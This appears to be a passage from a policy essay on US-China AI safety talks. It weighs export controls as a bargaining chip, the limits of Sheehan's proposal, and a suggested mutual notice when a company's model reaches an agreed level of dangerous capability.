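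The Brookings essay lists the dialogue's relationship to export controls among the issues to settle. Sheehan, by contrast, says the United States should walk away if China offers safety measures only in return for looser controls, because a half-hearted concession wouldn't make anyone's AI safer. He seems right about safety work, which needs sustained effort. A chip count is easier to trade because it is useful to the rival even if the government declaring it is unenthusiastic. But the trade would probably involve the export controls themselves, which Washington is tightening.

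Chan told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Sheehan's plan is realistic by that standard, but under it each government would mainly learn how the other handles risk. Neither would learn how capable the other's unreleased models are or when the other's next large training run will begin, the two things that matter most to a government that fears falling behind.

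As a small addition to the incident channel, each government could promise to tell the other, within days, that one of its companies' models had reached an agreed level of dangerous ability, without explaining how the model got there. OpenAI's public notice about Astra already disclosed roughly this much, so the United States would reveal little that its companies don't already publish. China's mandatory registration and testing might let its government collect the same facts. The American government would have to rely on voluntary reports from companies or pass a law requiring them to report.
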